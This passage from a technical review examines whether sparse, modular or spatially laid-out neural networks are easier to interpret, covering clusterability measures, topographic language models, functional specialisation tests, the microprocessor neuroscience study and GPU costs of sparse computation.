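Weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues doubt that such models will ever match the most capable ones, and they had trouble keeping circuits readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, by a member of the team, calls this a "terrible cost". The advantage is that two parts of a network with only zero weights between them cannot interact directly, whereas a dense network has many small interactions that a researcher has to show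 are unimportant.

One way to avoid training a large sparse model is to connect a small one to an existing dense model. Gao and colleagues trained a small sparse model together with "bridges" that translate activity between the two. When they altered the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and translated the change into the dense model's activity, the dense model became much more likely to output the other type. They describe this work as preliminary.

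Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, add the sparsity after training. Their method approximates a dense weight table as the product of two sparse ones:

W ≈ AB

Each unit between A and B reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs, so a researcher can switch it on and off like a node in a sparse model. The team compared this method with replacement networks trained to imitate the same part of the model. When both reproduced the original model equally well, the team's method reached the same levels of sufficiency and necessity with fewer active edges. It also used less than 1% as much data. The team replaced all 48 weight tables in the attention and feed-forward layers of GPT-2 Small, but only one table in the largest model it tested, which has 27 billion parameters. Splitting a table into two dense ones did not give the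 same advantage, which shows that the sparse connections contributed to it.

Ordinary models may also be easier to analyse than researchers assumed. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues) found that the neurons in a language model's feed-forward layers describe its computation as sparsely as features from sparse autoencoders do. To improve interpretability, spatial or sparse training has to produce models that are easier to analyse than ordinary models already are.

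### Clusters without coordinates

Sparsity leaves a network with fewer connections but does not by itself divide it into parts. Researchers have encouraged such divisions without positions since at least 2021, when Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, measured how well a network splits into groups with the normalised cut:

n-cut = Σ W(Xᵢ, rest) / vol(Xᵢ)

W(Xᵢ, rest) is the total strength of the connections that leave group Xᵢ, and vol(Xᵢ) is the sum of its units' total connection strengths. If the connections inside a group have a total strength of 9 and those leaving it have a total strength of 2, its volume is 20, because each internal connection counts twice, once for each unit it joins. The group therefore adds 2/20, or 0.1, to the n-cut. A lower n-cut means more cleanly separated groups. Filan and colleagues divided every network into 12 groups,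 so the highest possible value was 12, and their fully connected networks started training at about 10.3.

They also shuffled the weights within each layer 50 times and compared the trained network with the shuffled versions, to test whether the groups depend on where the weights are or only on how large they are. Before pruning, L1 lowered the n-cut of the fully connected networks but made them less clustered relative to their shuffled versions. Dropout improved both measures, which fits Qian and colleagues' later finding that dropout can produce modules.

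An earlier version of this research, *Pruned Neural Networks are Surprisingly Modular* (2020), included networks trained on random data that they could not learn. Deleting their small weights made them more clusterable, but no more clusterable than random networks with the same distribution of weights. Sparsity can raise a modularity score even when the network has learned nothing. For the same reason, comparing a spatially trained network with a dense one exaggerates how much spatial layout contributes.

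Filan and colleagues encouraged clusters directly by training small digit classifiers with a penalty on the second-, third- and fourth-smallest eigenvalues of the normalised Laplacian, a matrix calculated from the network's connections. A network in four separate pieces has exactly four eigenvalues equal to zero. If weak links join the pieces, the fourth-smallest eigenvalue is slightly above zero. The resulting networks were more clustered, even relative to their shuffled versions, and lost little accuracy. Calculating the eigenvalues takes a lot of computation for large networks.

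Golechha and colleagues used the penalty that favours weights inside preset groups, which takes less compute. A small transformer trained with this penalty learned modular addition with all of its weight inside the groups. The best division of an ordinary image classifier into two groups kept only about 60% of the squared weight inside the groups, compared with 50% by chance.

In the main test of circuit size, image classifiers trained without the penalty had circuits with 61% more parameters on average than those trained with it. The difference ranged from 33% to 90% across ten image classes. But the penalty also makes a network sparse. If a layer has four equal groups and no connections between them, three-quarters of its possible weights are zero. The comparison networks had no such restriction, so the smaller circuits may come from sparsity instead of grouping. Testing an equally sparse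 network without groups would have separated the two effects.

The team also fine-tuned GPT-2 Small on Wikipedia text with four groups per layer. For predictions that the intact model got right, they tested each group with the others switched off. No single group was enough in about 30% of cases in the ordinary model, compared with about 1% in the modular model. The modular model's groups therefore work alone more often, but this doesn't show that they specialise, because several groups may duplicate each other and make the same prediction. The result is consistent with the team's later conclusion that modular training did not increase specialisation.

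### Modules that compete for inputs

Rossigneux and Haroun (2026) argue in *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* that separating the weights does not give modules different jobs and lowers accuracy. Their method makes groups of units compete instead of separating the weights. For each image, it measures the overall activity of every group in a layer and silences all but the most active one.

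One group could win every time, because a group that responds slightly more at first gets more images to learn from, which strengthens it further. The method therefore adds two terms to the loss, neither of which uses the images' labels. The first rewards a clear winner for each image, and the second rewards even use of the groups across many images. With four groups, each image would ideally activate one group, and each group would handle a quarter of the images.

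On a set of 100 object classes, accuracy stayed within about one percentage point of an ordinary network's. Classes from the same broad category, such as dogs or vehicles, went to the same group about three times as often as expected by chance. The other groups in the layer are silent, so the layer's output for an image comes entirely from the winning group. This is stronger evidence that the groups have separate functions than a correlation between a group's activity and a class, although it does not show how the group recognises a dog.

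The groups have to compete during training. When all of them stayed active until the end, they still developed preferences but could not work without one another.

The method does use some geometry. In most of the experiments, units had positions on a ring, and each group covered a stretch of it whose width could change during training. The ring let groups compete for units and increased the match between groups and classes, with little effect on accuracy. But the method produces specialists without penalizing connections for their length.

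### Language models laid out on a sheet

The best-known spatial language models arrange the units of each layer on a two-dimensional sheet. Their main aim is usually to reproduce the maps in the human brain, with interpretability secondary.

*Topoformer* changes which units can interact. In an attention layer, each token has a list of numbers called a query and another called a key, and the match between one token's query and another's key determines how much information passes between them. Normally the first number in the query meets only the first number in the key, and so on. In *Topoformer*, each number in the key meets the sum of a small neighbourhood of query numbers:

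Q M Kᵀ

Q and K contain the queries and keys, and M is 1 where two positions on the sheet are close and 0 elsewhere. Training tends to make neighbouring query numbers similar because they always act together. A second change restricts the layer's output connections to nearby units.

The model developed regions that responded more strongly to sentences about living or non-living things, concrete or abstract ones, and sights or movements, although it had no labels for these properties. The maps for grammar, such as whether a verb agreed with its subject, were much weaker. On GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks, the model scored 75.3. A model with the same single attention head and no spatial restrictions scored 76.9, and one with several heads scored 78.1. The team used one head to keep the maps simple, so the readable layout lowered the score by 2.8 points in total, 1.6 of them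 from the spatial restrictions.

TopoLM keeps all the connections and changes only the loss. Rathi, Mehrer and colleagues (2024), in *TopoLM*, placed 784 units per layer on a 28 × 28 grid and added this term:

½ (1 − corr(r, d))

For pairs of units in small neighbourhoods of the grid, r lists the correlations between their activities and d lists the inverses of their distances. The term is 0 when the two lists match perfectly, which means that nearer units always have more similar activity. The team treats the term as a convenient substitute for wiring length, although it does not penalize connections.

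TopoLM developed clusters of units that responded more strongly to either nouns or verbs. Moran's I measures this clustering and is 1 when neighbours are nearly identical and about 0 when the arrangement is random. It was 0.48 in TopoLM and 0.11 in an ordinary model. The human brain scans used for comparison scored 0.96, but scans blur together the activity of many neurons. After similar blurring, TopoLM scored 0.81 and the ordinary model 0.60, so smooth-looking maps are partly a product of the measurement. TopoLM's clusters were clear for concrete words and weak for abstract ones, as in an earlier brain study.

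TopoLM had a loss of 3.075, compared with 2.966 for the ordinary model. These losses correspond to perplexities of 21.7 and 19.4, where perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options for the next token. TopoLM was less accurate than the ordinary model on BLiMP (71% compared with 76%), which tests whether a model assigns a higher probability to a grammatical sentence than to an ungrammatical one, but it scored higher on GLUE (0.68 compared with 0.65).

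*TopoNets* applies its constraint to the weights. Each unit in a feed-forward layer gets a position on the sheet, so the weights from any one input form an image in which each weight is the brightness of a pixel. The method blurs each image and rewards the network when the original resembles the blurred version. Ranka and colleagues' penalty on differences between neighbours has a similar effect. On BLiMP, *TopoNets* models with 125 million parameters scored about the same as ordinary ones when trained on Wikipedia, and slightly lower when trained on a larger collection of web pages.

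The smoother the maps, the lower the effective dimensionality of the activity:

(Σλᵢ)² / Σλᵢ²

Each λ is the amount of variation along one independent pattern of activity. Three equally strong patterns give a dimensionality of 3, while strengths of 8, 1 and 1 give about 1.5. A network with fewer important patterns might be easier to summarise. But lower dimensionality here also means that neighbouring units duplicate one another's activity, so a researcher may have to silence a whole patch to see what it does.

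Weight sparsity encourages a model to keep a concept in one unit, whereas training for smooth maps encourages it to spread the concept over neighbouring units. A map can show where a concept is without making the circuit that uses it any smaller. The tests on all three models covered maps, language scores and resemblance to the brain. None showed that the layout made it easier to find a circuit, explain a weight or predict a mistake.

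Researchers can also make maps without spatial training. *TopoNets* notes that they can rearrange the units of a trained network so that similar units are neighbours. This doesn't reduce accuracy, but it also doesn't add the efficiency that is a goal of *TopoNets*. It may be enough for someone who only needs a readable map.

### The comparison that would decide the matter

The decisive experiment would compare language models trained with and without a distance term, with the same number of nonzero weights and the same loss. Gao and colleagues did not try a distance term, and Rathi and colleagues compared two dense models. The closest evidence comes from Zhang and colleagues, whose small recurrent networks became more modular when long connections were penalized more, even though the number of connections stayed the same. They did not measure circuits, and their networks were far simpler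 than a transformer.

The sparse training method makes such an experiment fairly easy to set up. At each step, it keeps the largest weights and deletes the rest. A spatial version could give every unit a position and rank each weight by its size minus a charge for its length:

|wᵢⱼ| − λdᵢⱼ

Suppose λ is 0.1 and only one of two weights can stay. A weight of 0.5 over a distance of 1 scores 0.5 − 0.1 × 1 = 0.4, and a weight of 0.6 over a distance of 3 scores 0.6 − 0.1 × 3 = 0.3. The two models end up equally sparse, but the spatial model keeps the shorter connection and the ordinary sparse model keeps the stronger one.

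Researchers should train a third model with the same penalties assigned to connections at random, which would show whether any benefit comes from geometry or from penalizing some connections more than others. They should train a fourth without a penalty and arrange its units in space afterwards. If people understood that model as well as the spatial one, the distance penalty would have improved only how the network is drawn.

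Matching the loss is harder than matching the sparsity. With the same number of weights, a spatial model will probably predict text less well than one that is only sparse, because it gives up some useful long connections. Researchers could train each kind at several sizes and compare models with equal loss, as Gao and colleagues did for sparse and dense models. They would also have to define distance in a transformer, where all layers read from and write to the same channels.

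Researchers should then run the tests that exposed weaknesses in earlier work on these models. They could count both nodes and edges, check the circuits on new kinds of sentences, see whether the search also finds circuits for nonsense tasks, and measure how many individual weights have a reliable explanation. They should also look for modules that consist of patterns across many units, because neither a map nor a count of connections would reveal them.

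Until someone reports such a comparison, the evidence favors sparsity as the source of the benefit. Sparsity has led to smaller circuits, more explainable weights and at least one correct prediction of an unexpected error in language models, while spatial layouts have produced maps. A developer who wants an interpretable language model therefore has reason to start with sparse weights and add a distance term only as an experiment.

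## Do visible modules tell you what a network computes?

A distance penalty can make groups of densely connected units visible in a drawing of a network, but the drawing may not help much in finding out what each group does. Two almost separate groups can do the same job, and every unit can take part in two separate jobs. Researchers have applied standard neuroscience methods to a computer chip that engineers had designed in modules. They had its complete wiring diagram, but the methods did not explain how the chip works.

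### How separate two modules must be

Béna and Goodman (2021), in *Extreme sparsity gives rise to functional specialization*, built networks whose structural modularity they could set exactly. Each network had two modules of 100 units. The units within each module were fully connected, but only a fraction p of the possible connections between the modules existed. Each module received an image of a different handwritten digit. The network had to name one of the digits if both were odd or both were even, and the other digit otherwise.

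This task has an obvious modular solution, in which each module recognises its own digit and passes on a single bit indicating whether that digit is odd or even. If structural modularity were enough to produce functional modularity, each module would specialise in its own digit.

For two equal modules of this kind, the modularity score is:

Q = ½ × (1 − p) / (1 + p)

Q is 0 when every connection between the modules exists. It approaches 0.5, the highest possible value for two groups, as the last of these connections disappear. Béna and Goodman measured specialisation in three ways:

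- They tested how well a retrained readout could identify each digit from a module's output.
- They searched for the weights needed to identify one digit and counted how many were in each module.
- They measured how similar a module's activity stayed when one digit stayed the same and the other changed.

| Connections in each direction, out of 10,000 | Q | Specialisation |
|---|---|---|
| About 1,800 | 0.35 | Little or none |
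| About 1,100 | 0.40 | The measure based on weights starts to rise substantially |
| About 100 | 0.49 | The other two measures start to rise |

The researchers could infer almost nothing about what the modules did from a modularity (Q) of 0.35, even though that is 70% of the maximum. With 1,800 connections in each direction, a module can receive far more than the one bit it needs from the other, so it can help to recognise the other module's digit.

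The threshold could be lower for other tasks. Béna and Goodman suggest that specialisation may have required such extreme separation because the modules needed to exchange so little information. Their Q also counts every connection equally, whatever its strength, whereas a distance penalty may make many long connections very weak without removing them.

### What else makes modules specialise

Béna and Goodman (2025), in *Dynamics of specialization in neural modules under resource constraints*, repeated the experiment with modules of 25 units. Specialisation was still weak when modularity (Q) was above 0.4, and rose sharply only when Q was near its maximum.

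Their main measure used a probe, a small separate network trained to identify a digit from one module's activity. If the probe identifies a module's own digit 91% of the time and the other digit 73% of the time, rescaling these accuracies so that chance (10%) is 0 and perfect accuracy is 1 gives 0.9 and 0.7. If the second module shows the reverse pattern, the network's specialisation is the difference, 0.2. Each module's activity carries more information about its own digit, but it also carries a good deal about the other module's digit.

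Several other conditions affected specialisation:

- **The relationship between the inputs.** Modules did not specialise when the two digits were usually the same, because recognising one digit then mostly settles the other. They specialised more when they received letters from two separate sets.
- **Resources.** Smaller modules and fewer connections between them both encouraged specialisation.
- **Access to the inputs.** Modules specialised less when both received both images. In that case the size of the modules mattered most, and they specialised when one module was too small to recognise both digits.
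- **The output.** A shared readout increased specialisation. When each module had its own readout and the more confident one decided, one module often made all the decisions and learned to recognise both digits.

Specialisation also changed while a network was running. When the modules had many connections between them, specialisation collapsed as soon as they began to communicate. When only one digit had appeared, both modules specialised in that digit. A label such as "the module for the first digit" may therefore become wrong after a few steps.

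A task with separate parts does not guarantee specialisation either. *Emergence of functionally differentiated structures via mutual information minimization* describes recurrent networks trained to hold two independent items in memory. Their units responded to mixtures of both items unless training also reduced the information that two preset groups of units shared. When the groups specialised, they took on different functions before their wiring separated, so someone examining only the wiring would have noticed the change late.

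### Separate functions in shared units

A network can also keep two functions separate without having any visible modules. Suppose that it stores two signals, a and b, in two units:

unit 1 = (a + b)/√2

unit 2 = (a − b)/√2

A later part of the network can recover both signals exactly, because a = (unit 1 + unit 2)/√2 and b = (unit 1 − unit 2)/√2. The table gives an example with a = 3 and b = 1.

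| Intervention | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Recovered a | Recovered b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.83 | 1.41 | 3 | 1 |
| Disable unit 1 | 0 | 1.41 | 1 | −1 |
| Disable unit 2 | 2.83 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Remove the pattern for a | 0.71 | −0.71 | 0 | 1 |
| Remove the pattern for b | 2.12 | 2.12 | 3 | 0 |

Disabling either unit harms both signals, so the network would not look modular in a test of single units. But removing one pattern across the two units harms only one signal.

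On a graph with unit 1 on the horizontal axis and unit 2 on the vertical axis, changing a moves the point along one diagonal, and changing b moves it along the other. Rotating the axes by 45 degrees lines them up with the two signals. A drawing of the network would not show this separation, because both units would connect to everything that supplies or uses either signal.

Saha and colleagues define three levels of modularity based on this idea:

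1. In unit-level modularity, each function has its own group of units.
2. In orthogonal modularity, the functions separate after a rotation, as in the example.
3. In linear modularity, they separate only after a transformation that can also stretch the axes and change the angles between them.

The third level is needed when the patterns are not at right angles. Suppose that unit 1 carries a + 0.6b and unit 2 carries 0.8b. No rotation separates signals a and b, but a linear transformation does, since a is unit 1 minus 0.75 times unit 2, and b is 1.25 times unit 2. Saha and colleagues limited how unevenly such a transformation could stretch the activity.

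### Measuring a double dissociation

To test for functional modules, Saha and colleagues looked for what neuroscientists call a double dissociation, in which damage to each of two parts harms only that part's own function. Their score is:

score = max(min(s₁, s₂) − max(c₁, c₂), 0)

Here s₁ and s₂ are the accuracy losses on the task each removal should harm, and c₁ and c₂ are the losses on the task it should spare. Suppose that removing the first part lowers accuracy by 60 percentage points on task 1 and 10 on task 2, and removing the second lowers it by 50 points on task 2 and 5 on task 1. The score is 0.50 − 0.10 = 0.40. If both removals lowered accuracy on both tasks by the same amount, the score would be 0.

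In the recurrent networks trained on 11 tasks, the two unrelated tasks were responding in the direction opposite to a stimulus and reporting which of two stimuli was stronger. The units formed separable groups when the activation function was softplus, whose output is always positive and has no upper limit, but not when it was tanh, whose output levels off at −1 and 1.

| How the researchers divided the activity | Score with softplus | Score with tanh |
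|---|---|---|
| By unit, based on each unit's activity | 0.59 | 0.00 |
| After a rotation | 0.73 | 0.37 |
| After a linear transformation | 0.70 | 0.47 |

In the tanh network, a linear transformation separated the two functions better than a rotation did, but the score was still far below the maximum of 1. The softplus network's units formed fairly clear modules, even though they had no positions and training included no distance penalty. Its score fell slightly, from 0.73 with a rotation to 0.70 with a linear transformation. Every rotation is also a linear transformation, so the drop probably reflects an imperfect search.

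A flexible transformation might create modules that the network doesn't have, so Saha and colleagues ran several controls. In ten networks trained on a different task, judging either motion or colour depending on a cue, the linear transformation scored 0.261 on average. Random transformations with the same amount of stretching scored 0.0009, and transformations fitted to shuffled answers scored 0.010. Among the 11 tasks, pairs that shared a step never scored above 0.052, even with the most favourable settings, so the method does not find separate functions everywhere.

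The motion and colour networks also show that researchers can read information from a network's activity that the network may not use. In each network, the team found the single activity pattern that best tracked the motion signal and the one that best tracked the colour signal. These patterns accounted for about three-quarters of the variation in the signals, but removing either one changed accuracy by less than half a percentage point. Decisions were affected only when the team removed larger sets of patterns.

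### Grammar and meaning in language models

Saha and colleagues applied the same three levels to language models with 160 million to 1.5 billion parameters. They looked for one part of the activity that represents grammar and another that represents meaning. To separate the two, they used paraphrases, which change the grammatical form but keep the meaning, and sentences that keep the form but change the words. For example, "Birds communicate through songs in their throats when nesting" has the same form as "Humans sweat through pores on their skin when exercising".

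They then used each part to search for the stored sentence closest to a given one. The selectivity for grammar is 1 if only the grammar part can find sentences with the same form, and 0 if the meaning part finds them equally often. The selectivity for meaning works the same way with paraphrases. For the closest match, in the model with the most detailed results, the scores were:

| How the researchers divided the activity | Selectivity for grammar | Selectivity for meaning |
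|---|---|---|
| By unit | 0.33 | 0.16 |
| After a rotation | 0.85 | 0.67 |
| After a linear transformation | 0.94 | 0.66 |

Grammar and meaning are therefore much easier to separate as patterns than as groups of units. The researchers did not disable either part in the language models, so the result concerns how the models store grammar and meaning, not whether they use them separately. The same team found in the motion and colour networks that how a network stores information can be very different from how it uses it.

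An ordinary language model may already have modules that a map of its units cannot show, so a researcher who found no clusters on the map could wrongly conclude that the model's functions are inseparable.

### The complete wiring of a microprocessor

The same wiring can produce different activity depending on unknown properties of the neurons, so a wiring diagram only partly explains a brain's activity. Jonas and Kording (2017), in *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, avoided this problem by studying a machine with no unknown properties, the MOS 6502 processor. It was used in early home computers and, in a nearly identical version, in an Atari game console.

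Other researchers had photographed the chip under a microscope and mapped the connections among its 3,510 transistors, the switches that make up its circuits. The map was accurate enough to simulate the chip running *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. In the simulation, Jonas and Kording could record every transistor at every moment and disable any of them.

Jonas and Kording also knew what a good explanation of the processor would look like. The processor fetches an instruction from memory and decodes it. The decoded signals control the registers, which hold numbers, and a unit that does arithmetic. This unit contains adders, which are made of logic gates, which are made of transistors. They asked whether standard methods from neuroscience would lead to this description.

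| Method | What it found | What it missed |
|---|---|---|
| Grouping transistors by their connections | Several "types", including ones that store information and ones that invert signals | The chip has only one physical type of transistor, and the groups do not explain the computation |
| Relating each transistor's activity to the brightness of the screen | A few transistors with a strong preference for certain brightness levels | The examples the researchers examined have no direct role in setting brightness |
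| Averaging activity within regions | Rhythms similar to those in brains | The rhythms are by-products of the computation |
| Using one region's past activity to predict another's | Some real influences, such as registers affecting the accumulator, which holds results | In one game, it missed the accumulator's influence on the registers |
| Reducing all activity to six patterns | The clock signal and the switch between reading and writing memory | How the processor uses these signals to carry out instructions |

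The team also disabled the transistors one at a time and checked whether each game still produced its first image. Disabling 1,565 of them had no effect, and disabling 1,560 stopped all three games. Another 186 were necessary for only one game. Some of these were necessary only for *Donkey Kong*, but they do simple operations that any program might use, so it would be misleading to call them "*Donkey Kong* transistors".

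It is easy to make the same mistake with a trained network. If disabling a group of units ruins performance on one task but not another, only the first of those tasks requires the group. But the group may perform a more general operation than either task, and a third task could also depend on it.

The chip was also a favourable case because it has modules in definite places and engineers know what each one does. Jonas and Kording accept that disabling larger parts, such as the separate graphics chip, might show roughly where different functions are. They regard this as only an early step, because knowing which part performs a function does not explain how that part produces its output. They also acknowledge that they could not have simulated the chip without its wiring diagram.

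### Replies to the microprocessor study

The methods may have failed partly because the tests were crude. A game uses many operations at once, and the simulation covered only the first few seconds of each game. Jonas and Kording suggest that disabling transistors would be more informative if the chip repeated a single operation, such as addition. They also say a good theory would have helped, because someone who knew that processors contain adders could have searched for one.

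Fakhar and Hilgetag (2022), in *Systematic perturbation of an artificial neural network*, point out that damage to one part of a network can disturb distant parts that have no direct connection to it. They argue that even testing every part, one at a time, may not reveal what each one contributes. For example, if two units can replace each other, disabling either one alone has no effect, although the network needs at least one of them.

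In *Can we reverse engineer the brain like a computer?*, Benster proposes activating parts as well as disabling them. A researcher could set one transistor's inputs and observe its output, then do the same with a few transistors at a time to identify the logic gates. Repeating this for larger circuits would reveal adders and other modules, and the wiring diagram would then show how they fit together. Benster thinks this would be harder for brains, because we don't know whether they have such a hierarchy of modules.

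A different objection is that a processor is too unlike a brain to be a good test of these methods. Lindsay (2022), in *Testing the Tools of Systems Neuroscience on Artificial Neural Networks*, recommends artificial networks instead. Their units combine many inputs as neurons do, and the networks acquire their abilities through learning. Researchers can also observe and change every unit, so they cannot blame missing data when an explanation fails.

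Jonas and Kording valued the chip because they already knew how it worked. Lindsay considers this a weakness, because researchers who know the answer may credit a method with finding it when they relied heavily on what they already knew. Several demonstrations of BIMT have this problem, since they used formulas whose parts the researchers already knew. Lindsay proposes instead using a method to form a hypothesis about an unfamiliar network, then testing that hypothesis with a new experiment. The bracket circuit in sparse language models passed a test of this kind.

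A visible module is a good place to start investigating what a network computes, but the researcher still has to state what the module does with its inputs and predict its output in new situations.

### Can a distance penalty give each function its own units?

Defenders of spatial training can reasonably reply that the two signals in the rotation example were hard to see because nothing encouraged the network to keep each one in its own unit. A distance penalty depends on individual connections, so it can favour arrangements in which separate functions use separate units. Saha and colleagues mention a related advantage for brains, where a circuit that needs one function can save wiring by connecting only to the neurons that perform it.

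The two-unit example shows how this could work. Suppose signal a enters and leaves on the left and signal b on the right, with one unit on each side. Connections within a side have a length of 1, and connections that cross have a length of 3. If the units pass on their input unchanged, the network can produce the same output by keeping the signals separate, with four weights of 1, or by mixing them as before, with eight weights of size 0.71.

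| Penalty | Signals in separate units | Signals mixed across units |
|---|---|---|
| L2 (sum of squared weights) | 4 | 4 |
| L1 (sum of absolute weights) | 4 | 5.7 |
| Distance penalty | 4 | 11.3 |

Unlike L2, L1 favours separate units, because its penalty is 41% higher for the mixed version. The distance penalty favours them more strongly, since it is almost three times as high for the mixed version.

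But the extra advantage depends on where the inputs and outputs are. If a enters on the left and leaves on the right, and b does the reverse, the distance penalty is 8 for separate units and still 11.3 for mixed units. The penalty for mixed units is again 41% higher, so the distance penalty favors separate units no more than L1 does. A distance penalty should therefore be most useful when each function's inputs and outputs are close together. In BIMT, swapping can move some inputs and outputs closer, but a function that uses information from the whole network will always require long connections.

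Experiments give some support to the idea that visible modules reflect what a network computes. Béna and Goodman found that limited resources encourage specialisation, and a distance penalty limits the resources for communication between distant units. Zhang and colleagues found that removing one group of units affected different activities more unevenly in networks trained with a wiring cost. In game-playing agents, disabling modules mostly affected movement along one axis. In the BIMT network that learned addition, the circles appeared in the values of individual units.

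The small transformer trained with BIMT looked sparse when drawn, but it stored an important quantity jointly in pairs of units. An L1 penalty also favours separate units, so these experiments don't show how much penalising long connections contributes.

The score from Saha and colleagues could provide a clearer test. Researchers could train equally accurate tanh networks with no penalty, an L1 penalty or a distance penalty, then compare the scores for groups of units and for rotated patterns. Tanh networks suit this test because they scored 0.00 by unit without any penalty. If the distance penalty moves existing functions onto separate units, the score by unit should rise towards the score after a rotation. If both scores rise, training has also made the functions more separate. Pairs of tasks that share a step would still score low, because a wiring penalty does not encourage a network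 to build the shared step twice.

### How superposition limits the answer

The rotation example has as many units as signals, so each signal could have its own unit. This is impossible in superposition because features outnumber units. If three signals share two units, no rotation or other linear transformation can separate all three, and disabling any one unit or pattern will usually affect more than one signal.

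Penalties on connections may make this worse. If a network needs 100 features and training leaves only 20 active units, the units must represent at least five features each on average, however short the connections are. With 100 active units, each feature could have had its own unit. Nainani raised this concern about BIMT. Ranka and colleagues tested a related spatial penalty and found that it left single units no more selective than before.

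Modules can still be useful when there is superposition. If the features that share a unit all belong to the same function, a researcher can disable the module without harming other modules, and can describe what it does even if its units have no clear labels. The boundary between modules is misleading if the features sharing a unit belong to different functions. A distance penalty could favour the first arrangement when features of the same function use nearby inputs and outputs. Researchers would still need other tools, such as sparse autoencoders, to separate the features inside each module.

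## Which physical constraints on brains have no counterpart in computer hardware?

Long fibres in a brain take up space, use energy and delay signals. On the hardware that runs most artificial networks, the distance between two units exists only in the training code, so removing a long connection saves no more than removing a short one. Computers also have physical limits, some of which resemble the brain's.

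The table compares GPUs, GPU clusters and neuromorphic chips. GPUs are the chips that train and run most large networks. The largest models need a cluster of GPUs connected by cables. Neuromorphic chips imitate neurons with electronic circuits, which usually communicate through brief pulses called spikes.

| Constraint on brains | One GPU | Cluster of GPUs | Neuromorphic chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wire takes up volume | No. The chip has the same wires whatever network it runs | Partly. All of a model's traffic shares a limited number of cables | Yes in some designs, where every possible connection needs its own device |
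| Signals use energy | Yes, but the amount depends on where the data are stored | Yes, and more when data leave a chip | Yes, and often more over longer distances |
| Signals take time to travel | Affects running time, but not the result | Affects running time, but not the result | Can affect the result, if the network uses delays |
| Wiring forms during growth | No | No | No |
| Each cell has a fixed position | No | Partly. Each part of a model sits on one GPU, but software can move it | Partly. Software assigns each unit to a circuit before the network runs |

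Growth is the only physical constraint on brains with no counterpart in computer hardware. A brain wires itself as it develops, so the connections that can form depend partly on which neurons exist and are nearby at the time. A chip is complete when it leaves the factory, and an artificial network usually has all its possible connections from the first training step. Researchers can imitate growth in software, but the hardware doesn't require it.

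Signal delays exist in both brains and computers but have different effects. In a brain, they determine which signals reach a neuron at the same time, and this can change how the neuron responds. A GPU waits until it has all the data for a step, so a slow transfer makes the program slower without changing its result.

### Why distance is only a label in a matrix multiplication

To calculate a layer's output, a GPU multiplies a table of weights by the activities of the units that feed the layer. It copies the table from memory in rectangular tiles, multiplies each tile and adds up the results. A layer with 5,632 inputs and 2,048 outputs has about 11.5 million weights, and the GPU stores, moves and multiplies all of them, however far apart the connected units are on an imaginary sheet.

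BIMT is premised on permutation symmetry, which means that units within a layer can swap places, along with their weights, without changing what the network computes. The running time doesn't change either, because the weight matrix stays the same size and the GPU processes the same number of tiles. At most, the last digits of the result may differ, because the GPU adds the same numbers in a different order and rounds as it goes.

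A distance penalty can push a long connection's weight to zero, but in an ordinary dense multiplication the GPU still multiplies by that zero. To save time, the software has to skip zeros.

### Scattered zeros and blocks of zeros

Most of a GPU's speed comes from Tensor Cores, circuits that multiply whole tiles of numbers at once. Gao and colleagues put the speed of an H100's Tensor Cores at about 989 trillion operations per second, compared with about 60 trillion for the rest of the chip. Software that skips individual zeros usually has to use the slower circuits. Even at full speed, those circuits would beat the Tensor Cores only if fewer than about 6% of the weights were nonzero. In practice, the team found them faster only when fewer than 1% were nonzero.

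*Learning Structured Sparsity for Large Models* (2026) replaced the weight table of one layer of a language model with a sparse table, in which 5% of the weights were nonzero, plus a small dense component. The weights took up 54.5% less memory, but the layer took 37.3 times as long to run because the software had to look up where each remaining weight belonged and collect the matching activities from scattered places in memory.

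If the zeros fill whole square blocks, the GPU can skip those blocks and treat the others as small dense tables. With custom software and the same share of nonzero weights, the layer ran 1.49 times as fast as the dense version when the blocks were 16 × 16 weights, and 2.33 times as fast when they were 64 × 64. PyTorch's standard software for block sparsity was slower than dense multiplication at every size tested, so block structure saves time only if the software exploits it well.

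The blocks also have to form during training. Forcing 16 × 16 blocks onto a model trained with scattered zeros raised its perplexity from 14 to about 1,500 at the smallest model size tested.

A distance penalty could help to group weights into blocks. If each module consists of neighbouring units and the software numbers the units by position, the weights within modules form blocks along the diagonal of the weight table, and the GPU can skip the empty blocks between modules. But one long connection between two modules makes the GPU process a whole block, or 4,096 weights if blocks are 64 × 64, whereas a long fibre in a brain adds only its own wire. A penalty on weights between preset groups, like the one Golechha and colleagues used, encourages empty blocks without giving the units positions.

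Recent GPUs can also speed up computation for networks with 2:4 sparsity, a pattern in which at least two of every four adjacent weights are zero. The theoretical maximum is twice the dense speed, but *Mind the Approximation* (2026) measured only 0.8 times the dense speed on an A100 GPU and 0.5 times on an H100, at layer sizes typical of vision transformers. The pattern suits modular networks poorly because it requires zeros inside the densely connected modules.

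A chip designed for scattered zeros would not entirely remove the problem. Gao and colleagues argue that it would need wiring from any stored weight to any arithmetic circuit, which would leave less room for the arithmetic. Wire volume would limit the hardware because the network's connections were irregular, even if they were short.

### The energy cost of moving data

Chips have real wires, and sending a bit along one means charging it. *Data Gravity and the Energy Limits of Computation* (2026) gives the energy as:

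E = ½CV²

V is the change in voltage, and C is the wire's capacitance, the charge it holds per volt. C is proportional to length, so a wire twice as long uses twice the energy per bit. Long wires also need additional circuits, which can make the energy rise faster than the length.

Moving a number often takes far more energy than calculating with it. In the table below, the figures for movement inside a memory chip and for HBM3e, a recent type of memory placed beside the GPU, come from *RPU* (2026). The rest come from *The Rise of Low Precision Floating Point* (2026). All figures are converted to picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per 16-bit number.

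| Operation on a 16-bit number | Energy (picojoules) |
|---|---|
| Add | 0.11 |
| Multiply | 0.21 |
| Read from a small memory on the same chip | 1.9 |
| Move 1 millimetre inside a memory chip | 3.2 |
| Read from HBM3e memory | 55 |
| Read from ordinary computer memory (DDR3/4) | 325 |

Fetching a weight from HBM3e takes about 170 times as much energy as multiplying by it and adding the result. GPUs save energy by reusing the weights they fetch. If a GPU applies a fetched weight to 100 tokens, the energy for fetching it falls to 0.55 picojoules per use.

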